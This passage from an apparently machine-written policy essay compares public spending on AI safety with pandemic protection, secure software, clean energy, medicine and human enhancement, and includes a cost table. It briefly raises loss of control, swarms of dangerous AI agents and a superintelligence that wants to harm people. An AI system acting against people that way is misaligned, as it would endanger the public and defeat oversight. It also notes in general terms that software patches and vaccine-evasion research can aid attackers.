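Supporters of AI can reply that it will speed up all these fields, so money spent on AI does more good than money spent on any one of them. According to Riddle, Kratsios makes this argument for the Genesis Mission. Suppose a cure needs 20 years of work at today's pace, and that in five years AI makes the research four times as fast. The cure then arrives after 8.75 years. Extra funding that makes the work 50% faster during those first five years would bring the cure forward by only about seven months. Without AI, the same increase in speed, sustained until the cure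 is found, would save almost seven years.

This reply is strong if AI speeds up the whole process. But AI can't shorten a five-year trial of a drug's long-term effects to one year, and people will still have to install air filters in schools. The reply is also weaker for defences against AI, because the AI that speeds up their development may itself be the threat.

Protective research may also come too late. The effects of research on productivity took 8 to 15 years to become clear in the American data, but Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months. Governments can act faster by installing existing equipment. Slowing AI would give them more time, so it works well alongside public investment in protection.

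Some defences may help attackers. When a developer fixes a software flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Research on how a virus might evade a vaccine could likewise show someone how to make one that does. Air cleaning does much better on Buterin's test, because a filter is almost useless for causing a pandemic.

The table compares these options with a public safety programme. The timescales and main weaknesses are rough judgements.

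| Option | Public cost | Effect on AI's dangers | Benefit if AI proves safe | Time to a useful result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety programme | About £66 million a year for Britain's institute, billions for larger proposals | Could prevent loss of control as well as misuse | More reliable AI | Months for tests, unknown for alignment | May fail, or make AI more capable |
| Pandemic protection | About $10 billion a year | Limits biological attacks | Fewer natural epidemics | Months to years for equipment, longer for new treatments | No help against other kinds of attack |
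| Secure software | $100 million in total | Makes hacking harder | Less cybercrime | A few years | Leaves other ways in |
| Clean energy | $3.1 billion in 2026 for US efficiency and renewables | Almost none | Less pollution and warming | Years to decades | Slow to spread |
| Medicine | Tens of billions of dollars a year for the NIH | Small, except for work on infections | Longer, healthier lives | Often a decade or more | AI may speed it up anyway |
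| Raising human intelligence | No established budget | Might produce better safety researchers | Possibly large | About 25 years for embryo selection | Ethical objections |

Only the safety programme works directly on getting AI to do what people intend. Pandemic protection and secure software can't replace alignment research, because a superintelligence that wanted to harm people could use something other than a virus or a memory error. But manufacturers already know how to make air filters, so a government with money left after funding the good safety projects could start buying them now.
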